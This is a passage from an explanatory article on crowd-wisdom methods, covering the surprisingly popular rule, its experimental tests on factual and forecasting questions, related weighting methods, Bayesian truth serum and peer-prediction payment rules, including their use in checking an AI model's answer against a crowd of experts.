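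A small crowd can go wrong by chance. If only 10 people answer the Philadelphia question, there is about a 10% chance that nine or more will say yes, which is enough for "yes" to exceed its predicted share. With 100 people, the chance of a wrong result is less than one in a thousand. Prelec and colleagues also simulated ideal respondents with randomly chosen starting probabilities and vote shares. Individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%, while the surprisingly popular rule was almost always right in large samples.

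A large crowd helps only if people's private signals are conditionally independent, or nearly so. Suppose a television quiz mistakenly names Philadelphia as the capital, raising the yes vote from 67% to 90%. If yes and no voters make the same predictions as before, the average predicted yes vote is 84%, so the rule selects "yes", and polling more viewers won't change that. The rule can discount a shared influence if respondents allow for it in their predictions, but not if each of them takes it for private knowledge.

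The last condition is that each answer must be more popular when it is true than when it is false. For example, an investment fund might be either sound or a fraud. Fraudulent funds can invent steady profits, so 90% of people might call the fund sound if it is a fraud, but only 70% if it is sound. If the fund is a fraud and people predict on average that 80% will call it sound, the actual 90% exceeds the prediction, so "sound" is surprisingly popular but wrong. Perfect reasoners who understood this pattern would treat unusually steady profits as a warning, but real investors may not.

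An answer can also be equally popular in both worlds. In Schoenebeck and Tao's example, the members of a hiring committee start out 90% sure that a candidate is weak. A good interview might leave them 70% sure, so they would all vote to reject whether the interviews went well or badly, and the votes would contain no information about the candidate. Schoenebeck and Tao solve this by asking each member whether the interview made them more inclined to accept the candidate.

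### More than two answers

With three or more answers, several can get more votes than people predicted. Prelec and colleagues therefore give each answer a score, which they call the prediction-normalized vote. For an answer k, it is

(actual share of votes for k) × sum, over every answer i, of (share that k voters predict for i) / (share that i voters predict for k)

For ideal respondents, the sum equals one divided by the share of votes that someone without a private signal would expect k to get. The score is then the actual share divided by that expected share, and the answer with the highest score wins. In the Philadelphia example, "yes" scores (2/3)/(5/6) = 0.8 and "no" scores (1/3)/(1/6) = 2.

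The rule works if the people who vote for an answer always give it a higher probability than other voters do. This assumption can fail even when everyone votes for the answer they think most likely. In an example from Chen and colleagues, there are three possible answers, of which A is right, and someone without a private signal would expect each to get a third of the votes.

| Group | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Share of votes |
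|---|---|---|---|---|
| A voters | 40% | 21% | 39% | 31% |
| B voters | 45% | 54% | 1% | 35% |
| C voters | 44% | 6% | 50% | 34% |

The people who vote for A believe in it less than anyone else does. A gets fewer votes than expected, B gets more, and B has the highest score.

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by asking people for probabilities as well as predictions and using both to work out what the crowd would look like in each world. The Philadelphia example shows how this works with two answers. Yes voters give "yes" a probability of 2/3 and predict 6/7, while no voters give it 1/6 and predict 5/7:

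- 2/3 × t + 1/3 × f = 6/7
- 1/6 × t + 5/6 × f = 5/7

The solution is t = 20/21 and f = 2/3. The actual yes vote is 2/3, which matches f, so "yes" is false. With three possible answers, researchers need at least three groups whose beliefs differ enough for the equations to have a single solution. They then choose the world whose average belief is closest to the crowd's actual average.

The questions also become harder to answer as the number of possible answers grows. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) applies the idea to rankings. Five items can be ranked in 120 ways, and few people could predict the share of votes for each, so its method combines partial votes and partial predictions instead.

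### Settling a dispute between an AI model and a crowd

Suppose an AI model says that a tumor is benign and most doctors say it is malignant. McCoy imagines doctors who err on the side of caution, so that 65% of them would call a benign tumor malignant and 90% would call a malignant one malignant. Without showing them the model's answer, researchers would ask each doctor for a diagnosis and a prediction of how many doctors will say "malignant". If 65% say "malignant" but the average prediction was 78%, then "benign" is surprisingly popular, because it got 35% of the votes when the doctors expected 22%. This supports the model's answer with evidence that doesn't depend on it.

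The result would settle the dispute if respondents were ideal, but with real ones it is better to treat it as evidence and apply Bayes' rule. In the earlier example of a model that is right 90% of the time and a crowd that is right 80% of the time, the odds in a dispute start at 18 to 8 in the model's favor. Suppose the surprisingly popular answer agrees with the model in 80% of the disputes where the model is right and in 20% of those where the crowd is right. If it agrees with the model, the odds rise to 72 to 8, and the model's chance of being right goes from 69% to 90%. If it agrees with the crowd, the model's chance falls to 36%. Experiments are needed to show how reliable the rule is with human crowds.

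The rule cannot show that the model is right if nobody in the crowd has evidence for its answer. Suppose the model has learned from thousands of scans that a rare kind of tumor is harmless, and no doctor knows this. Perhaps 90% of doctors would call the tumor malignant whether it is or not, and they would predict that about 90% of doctors will say so. Then t equals f, and the expected difference between votes and predictions is zero. The rule will still produce an answer, since the actual vote might happen to be 89% or 91%, but that answer is due to chance. A narrow result in either direction is therefore weak evidence. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can only find the answer that best fits the evidence respondents have, and suggest making this explicit in the question ("Given current evidence, is it more likely...").

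A very small expert minority helps the rule little more than having no experts. If 2% of people know that the popular answer is wrong, that answer gets 98% of the votes, and people might predict on average that it will get 99%. Even with perfect predictions, researchers would need roughly 800 respondents to distinguish the two figures with reasonable confidence, and an average prediction just over one point too low would reverse the result. On open-ended questions, the right answer may not appear at all. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that when the majority of 16 responses from a language model was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 only 43% of the time.

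Adding the AI model to the crowd as one more voter changes little. If 65 of 100 doctors vote "malignant" and the model's vote is "benign", the share for "malignant" falls from 65% to 64.4%, and the model's prediction of the vote moves the average prediction by less than a percentage point. The rule counts every vote equally, so it gives the model's vote no extra weight for being more accurate than the doctors'. The model's accuracy should instead go into the starting odds of the calculation.

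Adding the model's vote to the crowd's changes the result only when an answer's actual share of the vote is almost equal to its predicted share, and in those cases the change is misleading. If 90 of 100 doctors say "malignant" and the average prediction is exactly 90%, the model's vote for "benign" makes that answer surprisingly popular, even though the vote itself is the only new evidence for it. Entering the model 100 times would have a larger effect without adding any other evidence. A crowd of different language models would contain more than one opinion, but *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) shows that the surprisingly popular rule can do worse than a simple majority with such voters.

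## How well the surprisingly popular rule does with human crowds

With real people, the surprisingly popular rule has done very well on factual questions with a tempting wrong answer, but it has done little or no better than a majority vote at predicting the results of games and elections.

### The 2017 experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes/no items for which they had an answer key.

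| Questions | Respondents | Items |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals (the same 50 questions, three times) | 51 business students, 32 Princeton students, 33 people from MIT | 150 |
| General knowledge | 39 Mechanical Turk workers | 80 |
| Skin lesions, benign or malignant | 25 dermatologists, each judging 60 pictures | 80 |
| Art prices, above or below $30,000 (the same 90 works, twice) | 20 art professionals, 20 graduate students | 180 |

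Across all 490 items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. People also rated their confidence on some items. On those, the rule made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 22.2% fewer than choosing the side with the higher average confidence, though the second difference could be due to chance.

The average hides a large difference between the two sets of factual questions. The rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. It had plenty of errors to correct on general knowledge, because the researchers had used pilot surveys to choose questions so that the majority would get about half wrong. But on 81% of these questions, the average vote prediction was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of items in the other studies.

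The rule can overturn a majority only when the majority is smaller than people predicted, so predictions near 50% give it few chances to do so. If people predict 60%, for example, a majority of 65% will stand whether it is right or wrong. The Mechanical Turk workers may not have known how others would answer, or may not have thought hard about it. They received a flat $5, while the Princeton students and one of the MIT groups could win a bonus for accurate predictions.

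The art prices show how the rule can correct a crowd that is too cautious. Respondents put each work into one of four price ranges and predicted what share of their group would price it above $30,000. People assume expensive works are rare, so someone who doesn't recognize a painting will sensibly guess low. A majority vote counts this common knowledge once for every respondent, like the newspaper report in the earlier example. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of choosing a price above $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time.

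The professionals' predictions allowed for this caution, so the rule lowered the share of votes needed for a "high price" verdict from 50% to about 25%. If 6 of 20 professionals call a work expensive, they are outvoted, but the rule still gives a "high price" verdict because 30% is more than the expected 25%. For 14 of the 20 professionals, the chance of calling a work expensive rose significantly with its actual price, compared with only 5 of the 20 graduate students. If votes were unrelated to actual prices, lowering the threshold would only swap one kind of error for another.

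### Forecasting games and elections

In all these experiments the right answer already existed, and some respondents might have known it, but nobody can know the winner of a game that hasn't been played. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, recruited 100 Mechanical Turk workers in each week of an American football season. The workers predicted the winner of every game and the share of other people who would agree with them. The main analysis used only those who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", about 18 people a week.

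The rule picked 170 of the 256 winners, slightly fewer than the majority of the self-rated experts, who picked 172.5 (a tied vote counts as half). *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”* corrected a coding error that had put the rule ahead, with 174. The rule did much worse when Lee and colleagues used all the participants instead of just the experts.

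In the corrected figures, the rule alone was right in 41 games and the majority alone in 39, if the nine tied votes count as errors by the majority. So when the two disagreed, the rule was right about half the time.

Disagreement between the rule and the majority still doubled the odds that the majority was wrong. The rule's answer differed from the majority's in 41 of the 88 games that the majority got wrong (47%) and in 39 of the 168 that it got right (23%). Some of this effect is probably due to close votes, which are less reliable and easier to overturn. In the earlier example, a model that disagreed with the crowd had a 69% chance of being right, which rose to 90% when the rule agreed with the model. With the football rates, it would rise to only about 82%.

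Small groups hurt the rule's performance. In one game, 22% of the self-rated experts picked the Cleveland Browns and the average prediction was 20%, so the rule chose the Browns, who lost. Each week's group had 12 to 33 members, so a single vote was worth three to eight percentage points, more than the two-point gap.

In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three more forecasting tests and registered their plans in advance. Students predicted 216 football games, Mechanical Turk workers predicted 110 races in the 2018 US elections, and a group of mostly basketball fans from online forums predicted 465 games. In the first two tests, the researchers identified experts by their scores on a knowledge quiz. They planned to do the same for basketball, but too few of the experts made predictions each week, so the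 researchers treated the whole group as knowledgeable.

Among students and workers in general, the rule got five and a half fewer football games right than the majority, but one more election race right. It did slightly better than the majority among the quiz-tested experts and the basketball fans. Among people who merely rated themselves "extremely knowledgeable" about politics, it got six more races wrong than the majority.

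Across the three knowledgeable groups, the rule made 534 correct forecasts out of 791 and the majority made 521.5, so the rule made about 5% fewer errors. If the two methods disagreed on a fifth of the events, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Rutchick and colleagues called their findings inconclusive. The website FiveThirtyEight, which used statistical models, beat the rule in all three tests.

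A small test that finds no clear advantage for the rule is only weak evidence against it. Prelec and colleagues simulated studies with 50 questions and 30 ideal respondents, and the rule's advantage over majority vote was statistically significant in only 40% of them. The forecasting tests had more questions, but real forecasters are less reliable than ideal respondents.

### Two larger tests on facts

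The rule did much better when other researchers returned to factual questions. In *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022) collected answers and predictions about the 50 state capitals from 89 people, and also used 500 true/false statements from school science. In *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025) later compared several methods on these data. The majority got 24 capitals wrong and the rule got 7. On the science statements, the majority made 114 errors and the rule made 81, or 29% fewer.

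The table puts these results next to the forecasts.

| Questions | Crowd | Total | Majority right | Rule right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | General | 50 | 26 | 43 |
| School science | General | 500 | 386 | 419 |
| Football, 2017 season | Self-rated experts | 256 | 172.5 | 170 |
| Football, 2018 season | Students | 216 | 116.5 | 111 |
| Football, 2018 season | Quiz-tested experts | 216 | 127.5 | 130 |
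| Elections | General | 110 | 87 | 88 |
| Elections | Self-rated experts | 110 | 85 | 79 |
| Elections | Quiz-tested experts | 110 | 87.5 | 91 |
| Basketball | Mostly fans | 465 | 306.5 | 313 |

### Which questions suit the rule

State capital questions are close to ideal for the rule. Each asks whether a state's largest city is its capital, which is true in only 17 states. All 24 of the majority's errors in the newer data were in the other 33 states, where the familiar city is not the capital, as with Philadelphia in Pennsylvania. The 48% reduction in errors in 2017 is therefore a poor guide to how the rule would do on questions not chosen for their tempting wrong answers.

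The science statements suggest that the rule helps most at medium difficulty. They came in five sets of 100, graded by school year. In the easiest set, the majority made three errors and the rule made four. Nearly everyone knows that a statement like "omnivores only eat meat" is false, so the rule has almost nothing to correct and will usually be wrong when it overrules the majority. The rule cut the errors from 29 to 15 in the middle set, but only from 32 to 27 in the hardest. Zhang and colleagues found that people who answered correctly were also better at predicting the crowd's average answer, but less so on harder questions. They suggest that experts find it harder to judge what the rest of the crowd knows about those questions.

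Luck also limits how accurate forecasts can be. A team with a 70% chance of winning loses three times in ten, and no way of counting votes can identify those losses in advance. In another dataset that Zhang and colleagues examined, people predicted 120 college basketball games. The betting favorites won 93 of them, so always picking the favorite would have produced 27 errors. The crowd's majority made 30, which left very little for a better method to fix, and every method the researchers tried made between 29 and 31.

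The rule also needs an expert minority. Without one, it overrules the majority mostly by chance, which makes its answers less accurate when the majority is usually right. This may be why the rule did badly with students who knew little about football. Choosing respondents by a quiz seems to help, but choosing them by self-rated expertise has given mixed results. In the 2017 football season, the rule did much better with self-rated experts than with all respondents, but in the elections it did worse with them, perhaps because only about seven self-rated experts predicted each race.

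### Other ways to use predictions

The surprisingly popular rule chooses an answer using people's votes and their predictions of how others will vote. Other methods use the predictions to correct an average, give some people's answers more weight, or estimate how likely each answer is.

Minimal pivoting, which Palley and Soll developed, corrects numerical estimates. Each person gives an estimate and predicts the average of other people's estimates, and then

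corrected estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction)

In the earlier newspaper example, the true number of cases was 1,000, but everyone had read a report of 1,200, so the average estimate was 1,100. Each resident expects the others to have read the same report. If they reason correctly, their predictions of the average estimate will average 1,150. Pivoting moves the average estimate away from the average prediction by the 50-case gap between them, from 1,100 to 1,050, halving the error.

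Doubling the correction would give exactly 1,000, but only because the report and the private signals are equally reliable in this example. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) explains that the best correction depends on how much information people share, which researchers usually don't know, so minimal pivoting makes a cautious correction. Minimal pivoting also works on probabilities. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the average probability pointed to the wrong answer for 23 of the 50 state capitals, and pivoting reduced this to 5. On the 120 basketball games, averaging and pivoting each made 30 errors.

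Martinie and colleagues use people's predictions about others to find the experts. They ask each person for the probability that a statement is true and for the average probability others will give, then weight each person's answer by the difference. Someone with no private knowledge has no reason to expect others to answer differently, so their answer gets no weight.

In the Philadelphia example, people who vote "yes" give that answer a probability of 67% and would expect the crowd to average 60%. People who vote "no" give "yes" a probability of 17% and would expect an average of 52%. The differences are about 7 and 36 points, so each "no" voter gets five times the weight of a "yes" voter. A simple average of the crowd's probabilities is exactly 50%, which favors neither answer, while the weighted average is 31%, which correctly favors "no".

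Martinie and colleagues tested this method on 500 school-science statements with 459 participants. They pushed every method's probabilities toward 0 or 1 with the same formula, then scored them from 0 to 100, where 100 is a perfect forecast. The weighted average scored 6.2 points higher than the simple average and 3.4 points higher than pivoting. The method also gives a high weight to a person who is confidently wrong and knows that others disagree, so it can only be expected to help on average over many questions.

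Zhang and colleagues propose a rule that is easier to explain. They split the crowd into those who say "true" and those who say "false", and take the answer of whichever group better predicted the crowd's average probability. In the Philadelphia example, that average is 50%. The no voters predicted 52% and the yes voters 60%, so the answer is no. This rule got 2 of the 50 capitals wrong, while the surprisingly popular rule got 7 wrong. On the science statements the two rules did about equally well, with 79 errors for this rule and 81 for the surprisingly popular rule.

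McCoy and Prelec's hierarchical model allows for mistakes in both votes and predictions. It starts from the same two possible worlds as the surprisingly popular rule, but assumes that people sometimes vote against their own evidence and that their predictions scatter around what an ideal reasoner would predict. It then calculates the probability of each answer from all the reported votes and predictions. If an answer gets 22% of the vote when people predicted 20%, its probability should therefore barely change, whereas the simple rule treats the difference as decisive.

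When the same people answer many questions, the model also estimates each person's expertise, meaning how likely that person is to receive evidence for the right answer. It performed well when McCoy compared it with other statistical models on data from seven studies. However, it requires more assumptions about how people make mistakes.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* breaks each ranking into pairs and applies the surprisingly popular idea to each pair, so four items need 6 comparisons instead of a choice among 24 rankings. In one of the paper's examples, 40% of voters put A above B, which is more than the average prediction of 34%, so the method ranks A above B even though most voters ranked them the other way. Respondents name the item or ranking they expect to be most common instead of giving percentages, and the method turns this into an assumed share above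 or below one half.

Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues tested the method on 720 Mechanical Turk workers, who ranked sets of four items in geography, film and art. It recovered the true rankings better than conventional voting rules, which ignore predictions, even when the votes and the predictions were each no better than random guesses. Asking for more detailed predictions seemed to help more than asking for more detailed votes. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) extends the method to longer lists by asking each person to vote and predict on only part of the ranking.

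## Bayesian truth serum

The surprisingly popular rule depends on honest reports but gives people no reason to make them. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule designed to reward honesty even without an answer key. It scores each person by comparing their answer and vote prediction with everyone else's, and the researcher pays people according to their scores.

Prelec designed the rule for private matters such as opinions, tastes and past behavior, where the honest answer differs from person to person. Weaver and Prelec explain in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2013) that if people were paid to agree with the majority, anyone who suspected that their opinion was unusual would earn more by hiding it. Under the truth serum, an unusual answer can earn a high score if it is more common than the group predicted.

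### The score

Respondents give an answer and a vote prediction, as they do for the surprisingly popular rule. Someone who gives answer k then scores

log(xₖ / ȳₖ) + α × sum, over every answer j, of xⱼ log(pⱼ / xⱼ)

- xₖ is the share of respondents who actually gave answer k.
- ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for k (multiply all n predictions together and take the nth root).
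- pⱼ is the share that this respondent predicted for answer j.
- α is a positive number that sets how much the predictions count.

The first term is positive if the answer got more votes than predicted. The second term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, which discourages people from predicting almost no votes for an answer to make it look surprisingly popular. In the Philadelphia example, where two thirds of people vote yes, an honest yes voter predicts 86% and loses 0.11 on the second term (with α = 1 and natural logarithms), while a yes voter who predicts 1% loses 2.44.

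A geometric mean is lower than an ordinary average whenever people's predictions differ, so both answers to a yes/no question can score slightly above zero. The surprisingly popular rule uses the ordinary average, so it can favor only one answer.

### Why honesty pays

Weaver and Prelec imagine a survey that asks people whether they have ever exaggerated the deductions on their tax return. People who have done it tend to think it is more common than people who haven't. If they know about this difference, they will expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts on average. People who have never done it will expect the same of "no", so both groups think their own honest answer will be surprisingly common.

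The same reasoning works in the Philadelphia example, where the geometric means of the predictions are 80.7% for "yes" and 18.0% for "no". The first term therefore gives yes voters log(0.667/0.807) = −0.19 and no voters log(0.333/0.180) = +0.62. Voters don't know the result when they answer, however. Yes voters think there is a 2/3 chance that Philadelphia is the capital, and no voters think the chance is 1/6. The table shows the first term in each possible world and the average each kind of voter should expect.

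| Answer given | If Philadelphia is the capital | If it is not | Yes voter expects | No voter expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.11 | −0.19 | +0.01 | −0.14 |
| No | −1.13 | +0.62 | −0.55 | +0.32 |

A "yes" voter who switched to "no" would gain if Philadelphia turned out not to be the capital, but would lose far more if it was, which this voter thinks more likely. Both kinds of voter do best by answering honestly if the others do, so honest answering is an equilibrium.

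The general argument uses both terms. With α = 1, an honest respondent's total score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the world that turned out to be real, plus an amount that is the same for everyone. Yes voters total −0.31 and no voters +0.61. The difference, 0.92, is log((5/6)/(1/3)), because no voters gave the real world a probability of 5/6 and yes voters gave it 1/3. A logarithmic score is highest, on average, when people report their own probabilities. A respondent who copies the other side's answer and prediction gets a score based on that side's beliefs, which lowers a yes voter's total by 0.62 on average.

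Lying about the answer while predicting honestly lowers the score by slightly less, 0.56. It lowers the score because a vote is only a noisy sign of which world is real, so voters on the two sides disagree more about the world than about how the next person will vote.

This argument assumes a common prior, private signals that are conditionally independent, and a group so large that one person's report barely moves the averages.

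### Honest answers and true answers

The yes voters in this example are honest but still get a negative score. Weaver and Prelec compare the rule to a school test, where students do best by giving the answer they believe, but a wrong answer doesn't mean the student meant to get it wrong.

There are two separate claims about the truth serum. The first is that people expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. The second is that, once the results are in, the people with the highest scores are more likely to be right. Prelec and colleagues rely on the second when they use surprising popularity to choose an answer. On the Columbia question, which has the same votes, "yes" scores +0.52 and "no" scores −0.54, so the right answer again gets the higher score. Both claims hold for ideal respondents, but the second also needs some respondents to have good evidence, which payment can't guarantee.

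### Tests with invented items

Weaver and Prelec tested the rule by asking people which names, products, films and technical terms they recognized. A third of the items did not exist, so anyone who claimed to recognize one was lying, careless or mistaken.

The first experiment had 133 participants. In the truth serum groups, the top-scoring third of participants won $25 each. In the other groups, the researchers drew the winners at random. Some people in each condition also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. In the second experiment, with 117 students, the researchers raised this bonus to 25 cents and paid people for their truth serum score after every item. The table shows how many of the invented items people claimed to recognize.

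| Experiment | No truth serum | Bonus only | Truth serum only | Truth serum and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The truth serum nearly canceled the effect of the bonus without simply making people deny everything. Every group claimed to recognize 54% to 58% of the real items, except the two that had only the bonus, which claimed 71% and 77%.

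In a third experiment, 27 people received payments based on the earlier scores, without any explanation or request to be honest. At first they claimed to recognize more invented items than the earlier truth serum group, but by the last quarter of the survey they did at least as well. This is the best evidence that the payments themselves can change behavior, though the group was small.

A fourth experiment compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. Both groups earned a bonus for each item they said they recognized. People who signed the oath claimed to recognize 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% under the truth serum.

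The fifth asked people to vote on giving $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US agency that funds arts projects. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical. Adding truth serum payments to the hypothetical vote lowered support to 47%, close to the binding result. Only 114 people took part across four groups, and Weaver and Prelec note that an earlier study by Barrage and Lee had reduced this kind of bias but not eliminated it.

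### Psychologists, coins and rating scales

In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the truth serum to estimate how many psychologists had engaged in questionable research practices, though they couldn't check the answers. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities and received 2,155 responses. The survey was anonymous, so they could not pay respondents for their scores. Instead, they promised to donate to a charity each respondent chose, and told the truth serum group that more truthful answers would mean a larger donation.

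| Practice | Admitted it without truth serum | Admitted it with truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Leaving out some of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Leaving out some of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |

Of the ten practices in the survey, only stopping early and unexpected findings showed significant differences after a correction for multiple comparisons. The truth serum tended to raise admissions more for practices that respondents found harder to defend, as expected if it reduced lying, but this pattern weakened without the data falsification question. Reading the higher figures as more honest also assumes that few people confess to things they haven't done, which seems reasonable for research misconduct.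 The truth serum group received both a request for honesty and a reward for it, so the survey can't show which mattered.

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, recruited thousands of workers on Mechanical Turk. In one experiment, 3,854 people flipped a coin five times and earned a cent for each "heads" they reported. If everyone had been honest, about 50% of the reports would have been tails. The control group reported 43%. People in the other group were told that an algorithm would measure their honesty and that the top third would earn 50 cents. They reported 47% tails, so a little over half of the bias was removed. Paying the control group more did not have this effect.

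The improvement probably came from the announcement rather than from the formula. One person's coin flip doesn't help predict another's, so if everyone were honest, everyone would predict 50% heads. Heads and tails would then both score about zero, and people would still earn more by saying "heads" because of the extra cent, so the truth serum gives them no reason to be honest in this experiment.

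Participants in the coin experiment never saw their scores, so Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of an honesty-measuring algorithm could by itself explain the result. In a similar experiment with dice, one group saw the current score next to each option. That group's reports were closest to what honest reporting would produce, but they did not differ significantly from those of people who only knew that an algorithm was in use.

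The truth serum may have little or no effect on answers to ordinary opinion questions. An earlier study by Schoenegger found that it changed how people answered on rating scales. Schoenegger and Verheyen repeated the test in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* and found no significant difference between the truth serum group and a group with no such incentive. Their study could have missed a small effect. People may also have had little reason to lie about these questions.

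### Trusting a formula that nobody can check

Respondents can't verify that honest answers will score higher. Weaver and Prelec told people that an MIT professor had invented the scoring method and published it in the journal *Science*, and that truthful people score higher overall. They think explaining the formula could confuse people or encourage them to try to beat it. Their participants seem to have believed the short explanation, and some learned from the payments. In a survey with one question and no feedback, respondents have only the researcher's word to rely on.

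The payments must also be worth more than whatever a person gains by lying. This is hardest with shameful or illegal behavior, because the researcher has to link each payment to someone's answers, which makes the survey hard to keep anonymous. The charity donations in the psychologists' survey avoided this problem, but they gave respondents less of a personal stake.

### Small groups

In a small group, the truth serum can reward lying. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example in which three people each have a good or bad experience with the same thing, such as a hotel. There is a 70% chance that the hotel gives 80% of guests a good experience, and a 30% chance that it gives only 10% a good one. If the other two people are honest, a guest who had a good experience expects a score of −0.45 for reporting it and +0.30 for claiming that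 it was bad. In a very large group, the same guest would expect +0.19 for the truth and −0.24 for the lie.

The cause is a correction that adds one imaginary vote for each answer to keep the formula from taking the logarithm of zero. The calculation also leaves out the guest being scored and one other person, so with three people it uses one real vote and two imaginary ones. The share for "good" can therefore only be 1/3 or 2/3, and both are below the matching predictions of 34% and 76%.

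This example contradicts Weaver and Prelec's claim that honesty is best on average even in very small groups. In their data, the gap between the scores for the two answers changed little as the number of respondents grew from 10 to more than 30.

Witkowski and Parkes fix the rule for questions with two answers. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara have stayed at the hotel. To score Ann's answer, the researcher starts with Bob's prediction, y, of the chance that another guest says "good". If Ann says "good", the researcher raises y by its distance from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. If she says "bad", the researcher lowers y by the same amount. Call the adjusted prediction z. Ann's score is 2z − z² if Cara says "good" and 1 − z² if Cara says "bad". Ann also gets a second score from the same formula, with her own prediction in place of z.

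This works because Ann's experience is evidence that Bob didn't have. If Bob's stay was bad, he predicts a 34% chance that Cara says "good". Ann's stay was good, and if she knew about both stays, she would put that chance at 66%. Moving Bob's prediction up gives 68%, very close to Ann's 66%, while moving it down gives 0%. Over all the possibilities, Ann expects a score of 0.79 for an honest answer and 0.66 for a lie. The repaired rule makes honesty an equilibrium for any group of three or more, and no one ever has to pay money, but it still requires a common prior.

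### Lying together

In a truthful equilibrium, no one can expect to score higher by lying alone, but a group can by lying together. Suppose a tenth of the crowd in the Philadelphia example, all of them yes voters, agree to answer "no" and leave their predictions unchanged. Their votes make "no" more common than people predicted, and each of them can now expect +0.29 on the first term instead of +0.01. With α = 1 the scores add up to zero, so the crowd as a whole can't gain by colluding, and any gain for the group is a loss for the others.

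People don't have to plan this. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, one group was paid a bonus for exaggerating, and their truth serum scores had no effect on their pay. In that group, claiming to recognize an invented item scored higher on average than denying it (+0.23 against +0.08), because people exaggerated more than the group predicted. These scores show that the formula can reward lying when many others are lying.

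Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If everyone swapped "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions, the scores would not change. A crowd is unlikely to do this by accident, though, and the scores give it no reason to do it deliberately.

### Choice matching

*Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) proposes a payment that is easier to explain. Each person's score is a weighted average of the accuracy of their own vote prediction and the accuracy of predictions by others who gave the same answer. Anyone who thinks their own prediction is the best available will want to be grouped with people who predict the same way, and those are probably the people who honestly share their answer.

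On the Philadelphia question, yes voters predict that 86% will vote yes, and no voters predict 71%. With the truth serum's logarithmic accuracy score, a yes voter expects −0.07 if matched with other yes voters and −0.13 if matched with no voters. A no voter expects −0.10 if matched with yes voters and −0.04 if matched with other no voters. Both therefore expect to score higher by voting honestly, but a yes voter's advantage is only 0.06, compared with 0.56 under the truth serum. A researcher would have to pay about ten times as much per point to outweigh the same temptation to lie, and more once the person's own accuracy makes up part of the score.

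Choice matching works with more than two answers, and most respondents can skip the prediction. It pays a respondent only if at least one other person has chosen each possible answer, so a group that agrees to all give the same answer earns nothing. Everyone swapping the labels is still an equilibrium.

The method also needs people who share an answer to make similar predictions, and people with different answers to make different ones. Cvitanić and colleagues show that the predictions within each group don't have to be identical, only closer to each other than to those of other groups. The condition can fail if everyone already knows how common each answer is, as with gender or a fair coin. For gender, they suggest also asking about something less predictable, such as a favorite drink, and having people predict how common each combination of answers is.

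### When the crowd sincerely believes something false

Paying people for honesty can improve a consensus if some of them are lying or not thinking. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, people under the truth serum spent 7 minutes and 23 seconds on the survey, almost a minute longer than the others, so part of the improvement probably came from their taking more care.

The truth serum did little about sincere false beliefs. In the second experiment, 54% of the truth serum group said they recognized "interjunction", an invented grammatical term, and 43% said they recognized *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*, a film that doesn't exist. These figures were about the same without the truth serum. Weaver and Prelec think many people really believed these items existed, because they closely resemble the word "interjection" and the two real *Sister Act* films.

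If a crowd still rejects an AI model's answer when the scoring rewards honesty, people are less likely to be hiding what they believe. But they may all have been misled in the same way. In the earlier example of a television quiz that misleads people about Philadelphia, the first term of the truth serum gives the yes voters +0.07 and the people who know about Harrisburg −0.43, even though everyone answered honestly.

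## Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that score a person's report by how well it predicts or matches other people's reports. Unlike Bayesian truth serum, it usually asks people only for an answer. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed the original rule for settings such as product ratings and academic reviewing, where forming an honest opinion takes effort and nobody can check it against the truth.

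### Turning a review into a forecast

Weaver and Prelec warned that paying reviewers only for agreeing can punish honesty. Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to be good or mediocre. Good restaurants serve a good meal 85% of the time, and mediocre ones 45% of the time. If Maria has a bad meal there, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that Tom, another customer, has a good meal from 65% to 54%, which is still more than half. If Maria is paid only when her review matches Tom's, she should report that her meal was good.

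Miller and colleagues, whose example supplies these probabilities, use Maria's review to forecast Tom's instead:

1. The researcher starts with the probabilities above, which the customers also know.
2. Maria reports a good or a bad meal.
3. The researcher updates the forecast of Tom's review. If Maria reports a good meal, the chance that Tom does too is 71%. If she reports a bad one, the chance that he reports a good one is 54%.
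4. Tom reports, and the researcher pays Maria according to the accuracy of the forecast.

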